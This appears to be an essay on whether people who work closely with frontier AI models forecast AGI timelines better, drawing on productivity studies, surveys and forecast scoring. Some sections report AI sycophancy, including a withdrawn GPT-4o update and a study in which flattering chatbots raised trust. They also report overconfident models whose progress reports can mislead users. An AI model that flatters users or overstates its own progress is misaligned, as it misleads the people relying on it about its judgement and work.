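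METR collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026 and had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the successful parts without AI. The results suggested that AI had made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks, depending on the person. When several of them gave their own estimates for a few days' work, every answer was lower than the calculated one. The calculated figures are probably too high, though, so this doesn't settle whether the staff underestimated how much AI sped them up. The model tended to give longer times than people did when METR compared the two, and it also counted work that nobody would have done by hand. METR treats the figures as a rough upper limit.

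METR also examined the seven survey respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of two respondents' work and was confident that both had overstated the increase. It was suspicious of two more because what they described didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two. The check suggests that the most enthusiastic reports should be discounted more than typical ones, though seven people are a small sample and METR was partly checking their impressions against its own.

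The survey could also have attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. AI companies' surveys of their own staff also ask people to imagine their work without AI, which is hard to do.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an annual survey of developers by the software company Atlassian, in which the share who said that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought AI's benefits had grown considerably. The models certainly didn't get worse. Developers may have started comparing AI with last year's AI or counting the time they spent correcting it, or Atlassian may have reached different people. Changes in how much people say AI helps them are therefore a poor measure of how fast it is improving.

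### What happens to the extra code?

Records of what developers produce avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes accepted into a project. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

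When developers started using AI, they submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests. The increase grew as they used it more, and by the tenth month output per developer had nearly doubled. The new pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. Still, this is good evidence that large gains can be real and that they take months of practice to appear.

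The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If people are checking the code less carefully, some problems may take longer to show up.

The records he and his colleagues studied also cover the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which many programmers considered a big step forward. They found no clear sign that the gains from AI grew after either release. This doesn't show that the programmers were wrong, because the records don't include which model each person used, and the company adopted new models some time after their release. But someone at the company could easily have felt that everything had changed in a month when the figures rose gradually.

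Writing code is only the first stage in producing software. MIT Sloan quotes an economist who hears from developers that AI lets them finish a day's work in minutes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the effects in data on more than 100,000 developers. Those who had adopted the full range of AI tools, including autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases. The study also found that more new apps had appeared across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased.

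Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much final output grows depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as they become interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which means that ten times as much code is of limited use without more people to review it, test it and decide what to build. In their model, even unlimited code would increase final output by only a limited amount. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After the firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

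Developers who say they now finish a day's coding in minutes may be right about their own work, even though their company isn't releasing software many times as fast. How much this gap matters for AGI timelines depends on the argument. Slow reviews at software companies have little bearing on whether AI can do a certain kind of cognitive work. But bottlenecks matter to Kokotajlo's argument, because he expects AI to speed up AI research, which has its own delays, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

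The gains from AI could be substantial even if users' reports greatly overstate them. Anthropic reported that contributors to its code were merging eight times as much per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers there could accomplish. That is much less than eightfold, but it would still greatly speed up a company's research.

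### Guessing from one answer to the next

Users also have to guess how a model will perform on tasks they haven't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

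They explain why this matters with two imaginary models. The first can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. The second can also answer every question in multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

A user might have 100 questions each on arithmetic, easier calculus and very hard calculus. They try one model, find that it can only do arithmetic, give it those 100 questions and get 100 correct answers. A second model gets arithmetic and some very hard calculus right, so they naturally assume that it can do the easier calculus too. They give it all 300 questions and get 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is more capable, but its accuracy is 67 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the first. The user has gained 100 correct answers and 100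 wrong ones, so they are worse off overall if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. They trained a small language model to predict how people's expectations would change and compared its predictions with the answers of eight large models. For a user willing to rely on any answer that was more likely right than wrong, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who would rely on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it was right, they fitted GPT-4 worst, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. People were too confident about the largest models when mistakes would be serious.

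The differences between models in the strictest case were small, and the comparison used simulated expectations based on seeing a single answer, whereas a regular user sees thousands. The models are also long out of date. One of them, Llama-2, could answer a question about economics and then fail at basic arithmetic, which would be surprising from a frontier model today.

Frontier models are still uneven in ways people may not expect. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics on Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. People tend to assume that someone brilliant at one kind of intellectual work will be competent at related kinds, and they seem to apply this assumption to AI more strongly than the evidence supports. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, and kept expecting this after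 seeing contrary evidence. The study is old, and today's heavy users have had much more time to learn. But someone who still has this habit would assume, after watching a model solve a very hard problem, that it must be close to AGI.

Users can't reliably learn what a model can do by asking it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models predict whether they would succeed at tasks, and all of them were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would get right, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several frontier models became more overconfident as they progressed. An agent's optimistic progress report could therefore easily mislead a user who doesn't check the work.

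People can also draw overly negative conclusions from a few examples. In Vafa and colleagues' study, a wrong answer was more likely to change people's expectations than a correct one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2015 experiments in which people became reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human. Karpathy's first group, who had laughed at ChatGPT's blunders, may have made this mistake. A model's failure at something a child can do reveals a real weakness, but it may have little bearing on whether the model can do a programmer's job.

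### Do chatbots impress people the way psychics do?

Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer and writer, argued in his 2023 essay *The LLMentalist Effect* that chatbots seem intelligent for much the same reasons that psychics seem to read minds. A psychic makes statements that sound personal but would fit almost anyone, and clients find meaning in them and remember the ones that seemed right. In a classic demonstration from 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same text, taken mostly from an astrology book, and told each of them it was an individual assessment of their personality. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5.

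According to Bjarnason, chatbots work in a similar way to psychics. The people who use them most are often those who already expect to be impressed. Companies train the models on human ratings, which rewards answers that people find convincing, and users read a plausible, generic answer as a sign that the model has understood them. Bjarnason thought that companies had adopted the psychic's method by accident and that it had fooled many of their own staff too.

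Some of the evidence fits this well. The developers in METR's first trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions and still thought it had made them faster, much as a psychic's clients remember the correct guesses. There is also good evidence that flattery affects how people judge a model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. When a chatbot took their side, participants rated its answers higher in quality and trusted it more, although it made them less willing to repair the relationship.

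A model that praises a user's ideas will probably seem to have better judgement than it does, especially to a user who cannot otherwise check whether the ideas are good. A confident answer can have a similar effect. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Someone who spends all day with a flattering and confident model may expect AGI sooner for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

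Some users' impressions of a model are more reliable than others. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that the update had looked good in its standard tests and that users who tried it before the full release had liked it, but that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI said it had been wrong to go ahead because of the positive results. In this case, ordinary users' impressions were misleading, while some experienced testers noticed a real problem that they couldn't measure.

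Bjarnason's comparison also leaves a lot unexplained. A horoscope seems accurate because readers fill in the gaps, but they can't make a crashing program work that way. METR's pilot tested whether a program ran faster, and people with the newer model achieved this sooner. In the Copilot trial, participants with AI finished their web server much faster than those without it but underestimated the benefit, whereas a psychic's client would overestimate it. Bjarnason was writing about chatbots in 2023, before agents could complete long programming jobs, and his argument is still strongest where people use AI for conversation and advice.

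Mathematics provides an even stricter test. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and the result doesn't depend on whether the mathematician likes the model or was flattered by it. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but a sceptic who has never used the model can do this too, and can rerun the computer's check and get the same result.

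People can be wrong about what a success implies even when the success is certain. The developers in METR's first trial wrote code that met strict standards, but they still misjudged how much time AI had saved them. A correct proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much the attempts cost, or how much people helped. An enthusiastic user may have forgotten the failures and a sceptic may never have seen the successes, so both would need a record of all the problems the model tried to judge its general capability from one proof.

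## Does the same experience lead people to the same forecast?

Working closely with frontier models has led people to opposite forecasts, and some people have reversed their opinions within a few months. Andrej Karpathy is the best-known case. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry was trying to pretend its models were amazing when they produced "slop". By the end of December he was programming mostly through agents.

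### Karpathy's reversal

Karpathy was already using agents such as Claude and Codex every day in October, and he called them extremely impressive. But by "agent" he meant something like an employee or an intern, and by that standard "they just don't work". He said, for example, that they could not remember what people told them and were poor at operating a computer. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years. When Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year or fifty, Karpathy said he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years and had seen how they turned out. The remaining problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

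He also had a more specific reason. He had just spent over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT clone from start to finish. Agents had helped him with a routine report and with rewriting one component in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well, but he found them "not net useful" for the core of the project. For instance, the models kept trying to replace his own routine for coordinating eight chips during training with the standard one. Patel pointed out that this mattered for forecasting, because most stories about a sudden leap to superintelligence begin with AI doing AI research. Karpathy agreed that his timelines were a bit longer because the models were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before.

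His habits then changed within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he did about 80 per cent of his coding by hand in November and left 20 per cent to agents, and that the proportions were reversed in December. At the end of the year he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy*, 2026). In the same post, quoted by Global Nerdy, he compared agents to a "powerful alien tool" that came with no manual. In February he wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks".

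Even so, he complained in January that agents made wrong assumptions and kept building on them, and that they wrote 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. He was writing about programming, and did not say in these posts whether AGI was still a decade away. His reversal is good evidence that agents had become useful to him, but using it to support a short timeline requires further argument.

Part of the contrast comes from Karpathy's choice of words. Willison noticed in October that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean a replacement for a human worker. Willison agreed that such agents were not coming in 2025, but thought very good coding agents had already arrived. However, Karpathy's complaint about nanochat was about ordinary coding agents, so he did change his mind about those.

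### Did the models change, or did he?

The models improved. Willison, who already thought highly of coding agents in October, describes November 2025 as the point when they "got really good". Karpathy's work on nanochat allows a rough before-and-after comparison. He first found agents more trouble than they were worth on the project, but five months later, in his two-day experiment in March 2026, they were improving it.

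But he had given them a different kind of task. In October he wanted code in his own unusual style, and no automatic test could check for that. In March the agent had a number to improve and could try hundreds of changes, keeping the ones that worked. Karpathy also said the main benefit of agents was being able to do more, such as projects that hadn't been worth the effort or that required knowledge he lacked. His Rust code in October had been such a project, and agents had already been good at it. So he may have become more enthusiastic partly because he was giving agents more of the work that suited them.

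He had probably also become better at using them. In *A Year Of Vibes*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) recalls announcing in June 2025 that he now worked mostly with Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off". The models were therefore good enough for at least one experienced programmer to work this way four months before Karpathy's interview. Karpathy wrote in December that failing to get a large boost from the new tools felt like a "skill issue".

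A small improvement in a model can also cause a large change in how someone works. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer has lost half an hour and still has to do the job. With an agent that succeeds 45 per cent of the time, the job takes 63 minutes on average, so doing it by hand is quicker. At 55 per cent, it takes 57 minutes, so it makes sense to try the agent every time. Better models were probably the main reason for Karpathy's reversal, since many other programmers noticed a change at about the same time, but his move from 20 to 80 per cent doesn't mean the models had become four times as good.

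### Patel, Ruthenis and Cotra

Patel had reached a similar conclusion to Karpathy's a few months before their interview. His *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) drew on the more than one hundred hours he had probably spent trying to build small AI tools for post-production at the Dwarkesh Podcast. He found it hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models and blamed this on their lack of basic abilities, particularly the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee would.

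Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, replied that Patel had a "Skill Issue". In his view, the limitations existed only for people who weren't using the technology fully, and a hundred hours of tinkering wasn't enough. This could be true, since the developers studied by He and colleagues took months to get large gains from AI. But critics can repeat this objection however long someone has tried.

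Patel has since shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. His main evidence is the speed at which AI has solved open problems in mathematics, METR's findings about Anthropic, and figures from the companies, rather than his own use of AI. At OpenAI, for example, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

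He then argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at. For mathematicians, a long list of solved problems is often a poor substitute for a new theory. But an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient. It can measure that, and it can use the change without understanding why it works.

Patel's opinion of AI as a colleague has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He is answering a reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day and wrote, "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel also uses it every day, and agrees that it is still worse than people at almost everything. They disagree about whether AI that is very good at AI research would soon fix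 its other weaknesses, and neither Jim's job nor Patel's podcast provides much evidence about that.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, deliberately sought first-hand experience in 2025 and became surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. Over a few months, Ruthenis used OpenAI's o3 for help with mathematical research and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 for coding. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis wrote that the models were useful but worse than expected at acting independently and at "actual understanding". Ruthenis thought poor prompting probably explained some of the disappointment, but not much, because many mathematicians and programmers described the same problems.

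Before the trial, Ruthenis had already predicted in *A Bear Case*, written in early 2025, that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. Someone who believes this may see a failed session as a sign of a permanent limit, while someone who expects AGI soon may see a bug that the next model will fix. But the models did worse than even Ruthenis had expected, so the trial did more than confirm an existing opinion.

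It was a poor guide to what AI would soon do in mathematics. Patel notes that about a year later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It is harder to say whether it was also a poor guide to AGI, because Ruthenis's main claim was about how the models work internally. Ruthenis also gave a chance of about 20 per cent that language models would transform or destroy the world without being AGI in this sense. It isn't clear whether Ruthenis still holds this view.

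In comments from early 2025, Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, largely accepted the case for rapid progress while getting almost no use out of AI. The absence of AI personal assistants had lengthened her timeline, but benchmark scores improving twice as fast as she expected had shortened it. She told Kokotajlo that her timeline would have matched his if the assistants had also arrived. She now works at METR, so her later views don't show what someone would conclude from the argument alone.

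Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* looks back at its author's forecasts from January 2026. The author, who works at METR, had predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By February, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, although the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 66, and the author raised the prediction to over 100 hours. The author had also given a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, which some other forecasters thought was too high. After the new results, 10 per cent seemed about right again. The big surprise about software made little difference to this forecast, which was the closest to AGI, partly because research also needs judgement and creativity, where models were still behind people.

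### Why is agreement among insiders hard to interpret?

Some insiders have moved towards longer timelines. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a senior employee of an AI company who did so during 2025. People in the industry had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. When it didn't, the employee concluded that this ruled out one possible route to very rapid progress. Outsiders' timelines lengthened that year too, with the predicted date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moving from July 2031 to November 2033. By the time Wiblin published this, opinion was already moving back towards shorter timelines.

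But many insiders who speak publicly expect AGI soon. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) introduced a speech he gave to the International Monetary Fund by writing that the early stages of the singularity, a period of explosive change driven by AI, were evidently under way. People who hear many insiders say such things may naturally assume that the insiders have all seen the same convincing evidence.

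Lab staff may instead have expected AGI soon before they joined. People who expect it soon are more likely to want to work on it, and those who stop believing it have a reason to leave. IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026) describes how a conversation with friends persuaded Tom Brown to leave engineering for AI more than a decade ago. He later worked at OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Karpathy was also won over before he joined Anthropic, in his case by using agents as an outsider. He joined the following May, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). A survey of Anthropic's staff that summer would have counted him as an insider impressed by agents, although he had formed that view without inside access.

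Employees also usually own shares in their company, which are worth more if investors are optimistic about AI. Karpathy wondered in October 2025 whether companies were overselling their models because they were "trying to fundraise". Money probably affects what employees say in public more than what they believe, but outsiders hear only what they say. Clark openly calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people responsible for it. Readers can therefore allow for a bias, but they can't judge its size from his disclosure.

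Colleagues also learn to interpret evidence in the same way. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who was struck that the insiders he talked to thought AGI would need several new discoveries and expected those discoveries to come, judging by the past rate. Outsiders can assess this argument from the field's history without seeing an unreleased model. If a hundred employees picked it up from each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had worked it out separately.

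A company could find out how much its staff learn from their access by asking every recruit for a forecast before they start and again every few months. If selection explains the agreement, recruits will already have short timelines when they arrive and will change little afterwards. If they learn from inside information, their forecasts should move after they join, and should move more among people who work with unreleased models than among accountants. If colleagues are persuading each other, forecasts will drift towards the team's average regardless of access. Companies often give a new model to some employees before others, and they could choose at random who gets it first. They could also compare recruits' forecasts with those of people who turned down a job offer.

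No AI company seems to have published data like this. The closest thing is an assessment of Anthropic by outsiders from METR. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that METR staff spent three months inside the company in 2026 and concluded that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. So people from another organisation checked at least one common insider belief, that AI is already speeding up AI research, and agreed with it.

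People who accepted METR's findings still drew different conclusions about timelines. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, used them to estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this forecast is too aggressive, despite having written an explainer that largely confirmed the findings. METR's report covers how far AI has automated AI research, but building AI that outperforms experts in every field may also require data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments.

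Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts have moved closer together since 2023, when their medians were 4 and 40 years. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, and Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Both follow AI closely for a living, but Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

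### Does working closely with a technology make people more confident?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance, found that the people who make a technology can be less certain about it than its committed users. The same is plausible for AI, because people who train models see the failed experiments and know which results were lucky. This pattern fits Wiblin's senior employee, who became less optimistic after seeing what reasoning training couldn't do. It may also fit the low gains that METR's staff reported in its survey.

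It fits Clark less well, since he co-founded a company that makes frontier models and sounds very sure about where they are heading. This may be because staff at AI companies are also some of the heaviest users of their own models, so they belong to both of MacKenzie's groups. Clark also describes his role as explaining AI to different communities, which is different from training models. A fairer test would compare people who run training with colleagues in sales or policy at the same company, and ask how wide a range of dates each considers plausible. Even then, being sure that a missile will hit its target is different from being sure when someone will invent a new technology.

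Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that researchers expect slow progress partly because they struggle with their current tools every day. Karpathy, Patel and Ruthenis fit this description fairly well in 2025. All three had trouble getting models to do what they wanted and took it as a sign that AGI was further away than enthusiasts thought. AI then improved faster than most experts had forecast, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

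Karpathy's difficulties with nanochat still pointed to a particular weakness. He could explain why it would matter for automating AI research, but it would have been a mistake to assume that it would last.

People who expect slow progress when their tools frustrate them will probably expect fast progress when the tools start working, and they could be wrong in that direction too. Karpathy's most excited posts came within weeks of agents becoming useful to him. The industry's timelines similarly shortened after the first reasoning models, lengthened in late 2025 when those models' limits became clear, and shortened again in 2026. Tadepalli thinks people are now "updating too quickly".

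Patel in 2026 and Cotra in 2025 avoided this to some extent, because they took rapid progress seriously even though AI still couldn't do jobs they wanted done. Both relied on the argument that AI will speed up AI research. That argument may be wrong, but other people can examine it without having the same hands-on experience.

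## Have the people closest to the models forecast better?

If working closely with frontier models teaches people something about the future, their predictions should be better than other people's. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued against expecting this. They wrote that industry leaders had a poor record of predicting AI and tended to say what suited their interests, and that universities had as much expertise as companies. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models, and many insiders who had promised that bigger models would be enough were now saying otherwise.

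One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had championed bigger models at OpenAI when the company needed to raise money. By late 2024 he was running a startup with much less capital, Safe Superintelligence, and warning that the data for pretraining was running out. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that he now had to convince investors that a small company could compete. That may be right, but his change of view could also have come first, since someone who thinks that making models bigger no longer helps enough has a good reason to leave a big company and start a small one.

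Insiders became very optimistic again within weeks. In January 2025, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely in two to three years. Neither period has ended yet, so only shorter-term forecasts can show whether insiders predict well.

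### Todd's scores

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters (who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly.

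Many of the forecasts come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions. Todd joined it in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most other panelists. The table lists some of the questions he scored.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
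| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
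| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest error was on the mathematics question. The researchers had all published at leading conferences, so general expertise in AI wasn't enough to forecast it accurately. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

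Todd's explanation of his errors has little to do with access. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes the best score from 2 to 4 per cent would take it from 10 to 20, but people tend to expect 12. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, which anyone with the published scores could have done, and his forecasts became more accurate.

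Todd may judge company leaders too kindly. He says it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take between six and 18. A year's delay usually matters little, but 18 months is three times as long as six. If forecasts of AGI are off by the same factor, AGI predicted in two years could take six.

The result also depends on which predictions people choose to score. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger grades the 12 public predictions about AI that it considers the loudest. Five had come due by August, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Predictions usually become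 famous by being extreme, so a list like this will make insiders look like worse forecasters than they are.

### Do the experts on the panel include insiders?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, recruited the experts in these comparisons from computer science, economics and industry, according to Gizmodo. As a group, they thought the rapid progress that company leaders predict was unlikely. The results don't show whether the people from industry forecast better than the economists, or whether those who use AI all day forecast better than those who don't.

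One result from the panel suggests that knowing a kind of work may matter as much as knowing the models. The panel asked when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters had been the most sceptical about AI in general, but they expected the fastest progress in their own field. They may know better than others how much of their work is routine, though this result comes from only one question.

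Epoch AI reviewed a different survey, in which 421 people predicted how AI would perform in 2025. Most of them had heard about the survey from AI Digest, which ran it. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

This group was much more accurate about benchmarks than Todd's panel. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts were 20 points too low for the hacking benchmark Cybench and seven points too high for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters did worst on revenue, predicting $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined when the figure was $30.4 billion. Many were also overconfident about revenue. Forecasters gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance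 of containing the figure, but only 58 per cent of those ranges did.

The people who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse at predicting the next year of benchmark scores than those who expected them later, though the difference was small enough that it could be chance. The results therefore give little evidence about which group is right about AGI.

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, though she didn't yet use AI regularly in her work. The reviewer worked at Epoch, which created FrontierMath, but expected in May that models would clearly pass 50 per cent on it by the end of the year. The reviewer partly blames this overestimate on an overreaction to OpenAI's o3, which had raised the best score from 2 to about 25 per cent. Other forecasters overreacted too, but their median went from about 30 per cent too low before o3 to about 10 per cent too high afterwards, so reacting to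 o3 still made it more accurate.

### Did AI write 90 per cent of the code?

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He didn't say whose code. The Information assumed he meant everyone's and, after six months, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. It gave an F, estimating that AI had generated only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production.

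In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt read the prediction more generously and considered only code at Anthropic. In October 2025, seven months after the prediction, he estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged, and 90 per cent in only a minority of teams. Amodei had recently told an interviewer that the 90 per cent figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about something he could easily look up.

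Greenblatt also worked out how much the miss should count. If Amodei's best guess was about four and a half months, he was presumably around 65 per cent confident that it would happen within six, which left 35 per cent for the actual result. Greenblatt thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving the actual result twice the probability the rival gave it, so Greenblatt must have put the chance that Amodei would be wrong at somewhat above 70 per cent. One bit is a small lead, and a few more predictions could easily reverse it.

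He expected Anthropic to reach 90 per cent after nine to 15 months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026, ten months after the prediction, that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. Cherny is not a typical engineer, but Mike Krieger, another senior figure at Anthropic, said that Amodei had been right. According to ITPro, Krieger said people had thought the prediction was crazy while staff "were already seeing that trajectory".

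Krieger's account is plausible. Anthropic's staff probably saw early that agents would soon write most of their code, and were wrong about the timing by months. Their error was much larger if Amodei meant the whole industry, perhaps because they assumed their own company was typical.

Anthropic could also influence whether the prediction came true. Greenblatt points out that staff might use AI as much as possible to learn how it works and to test the company's own products, and that AI can easily produce a lot of low-value code. He guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, it would make engineers less than twice as productive.

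### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and that date is close. Amodei had described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. Greenblatt took this to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He put the chance of this by early 2027 at 6 per cent, and thought it would be fair to judge the prediction at the start of July 2027.

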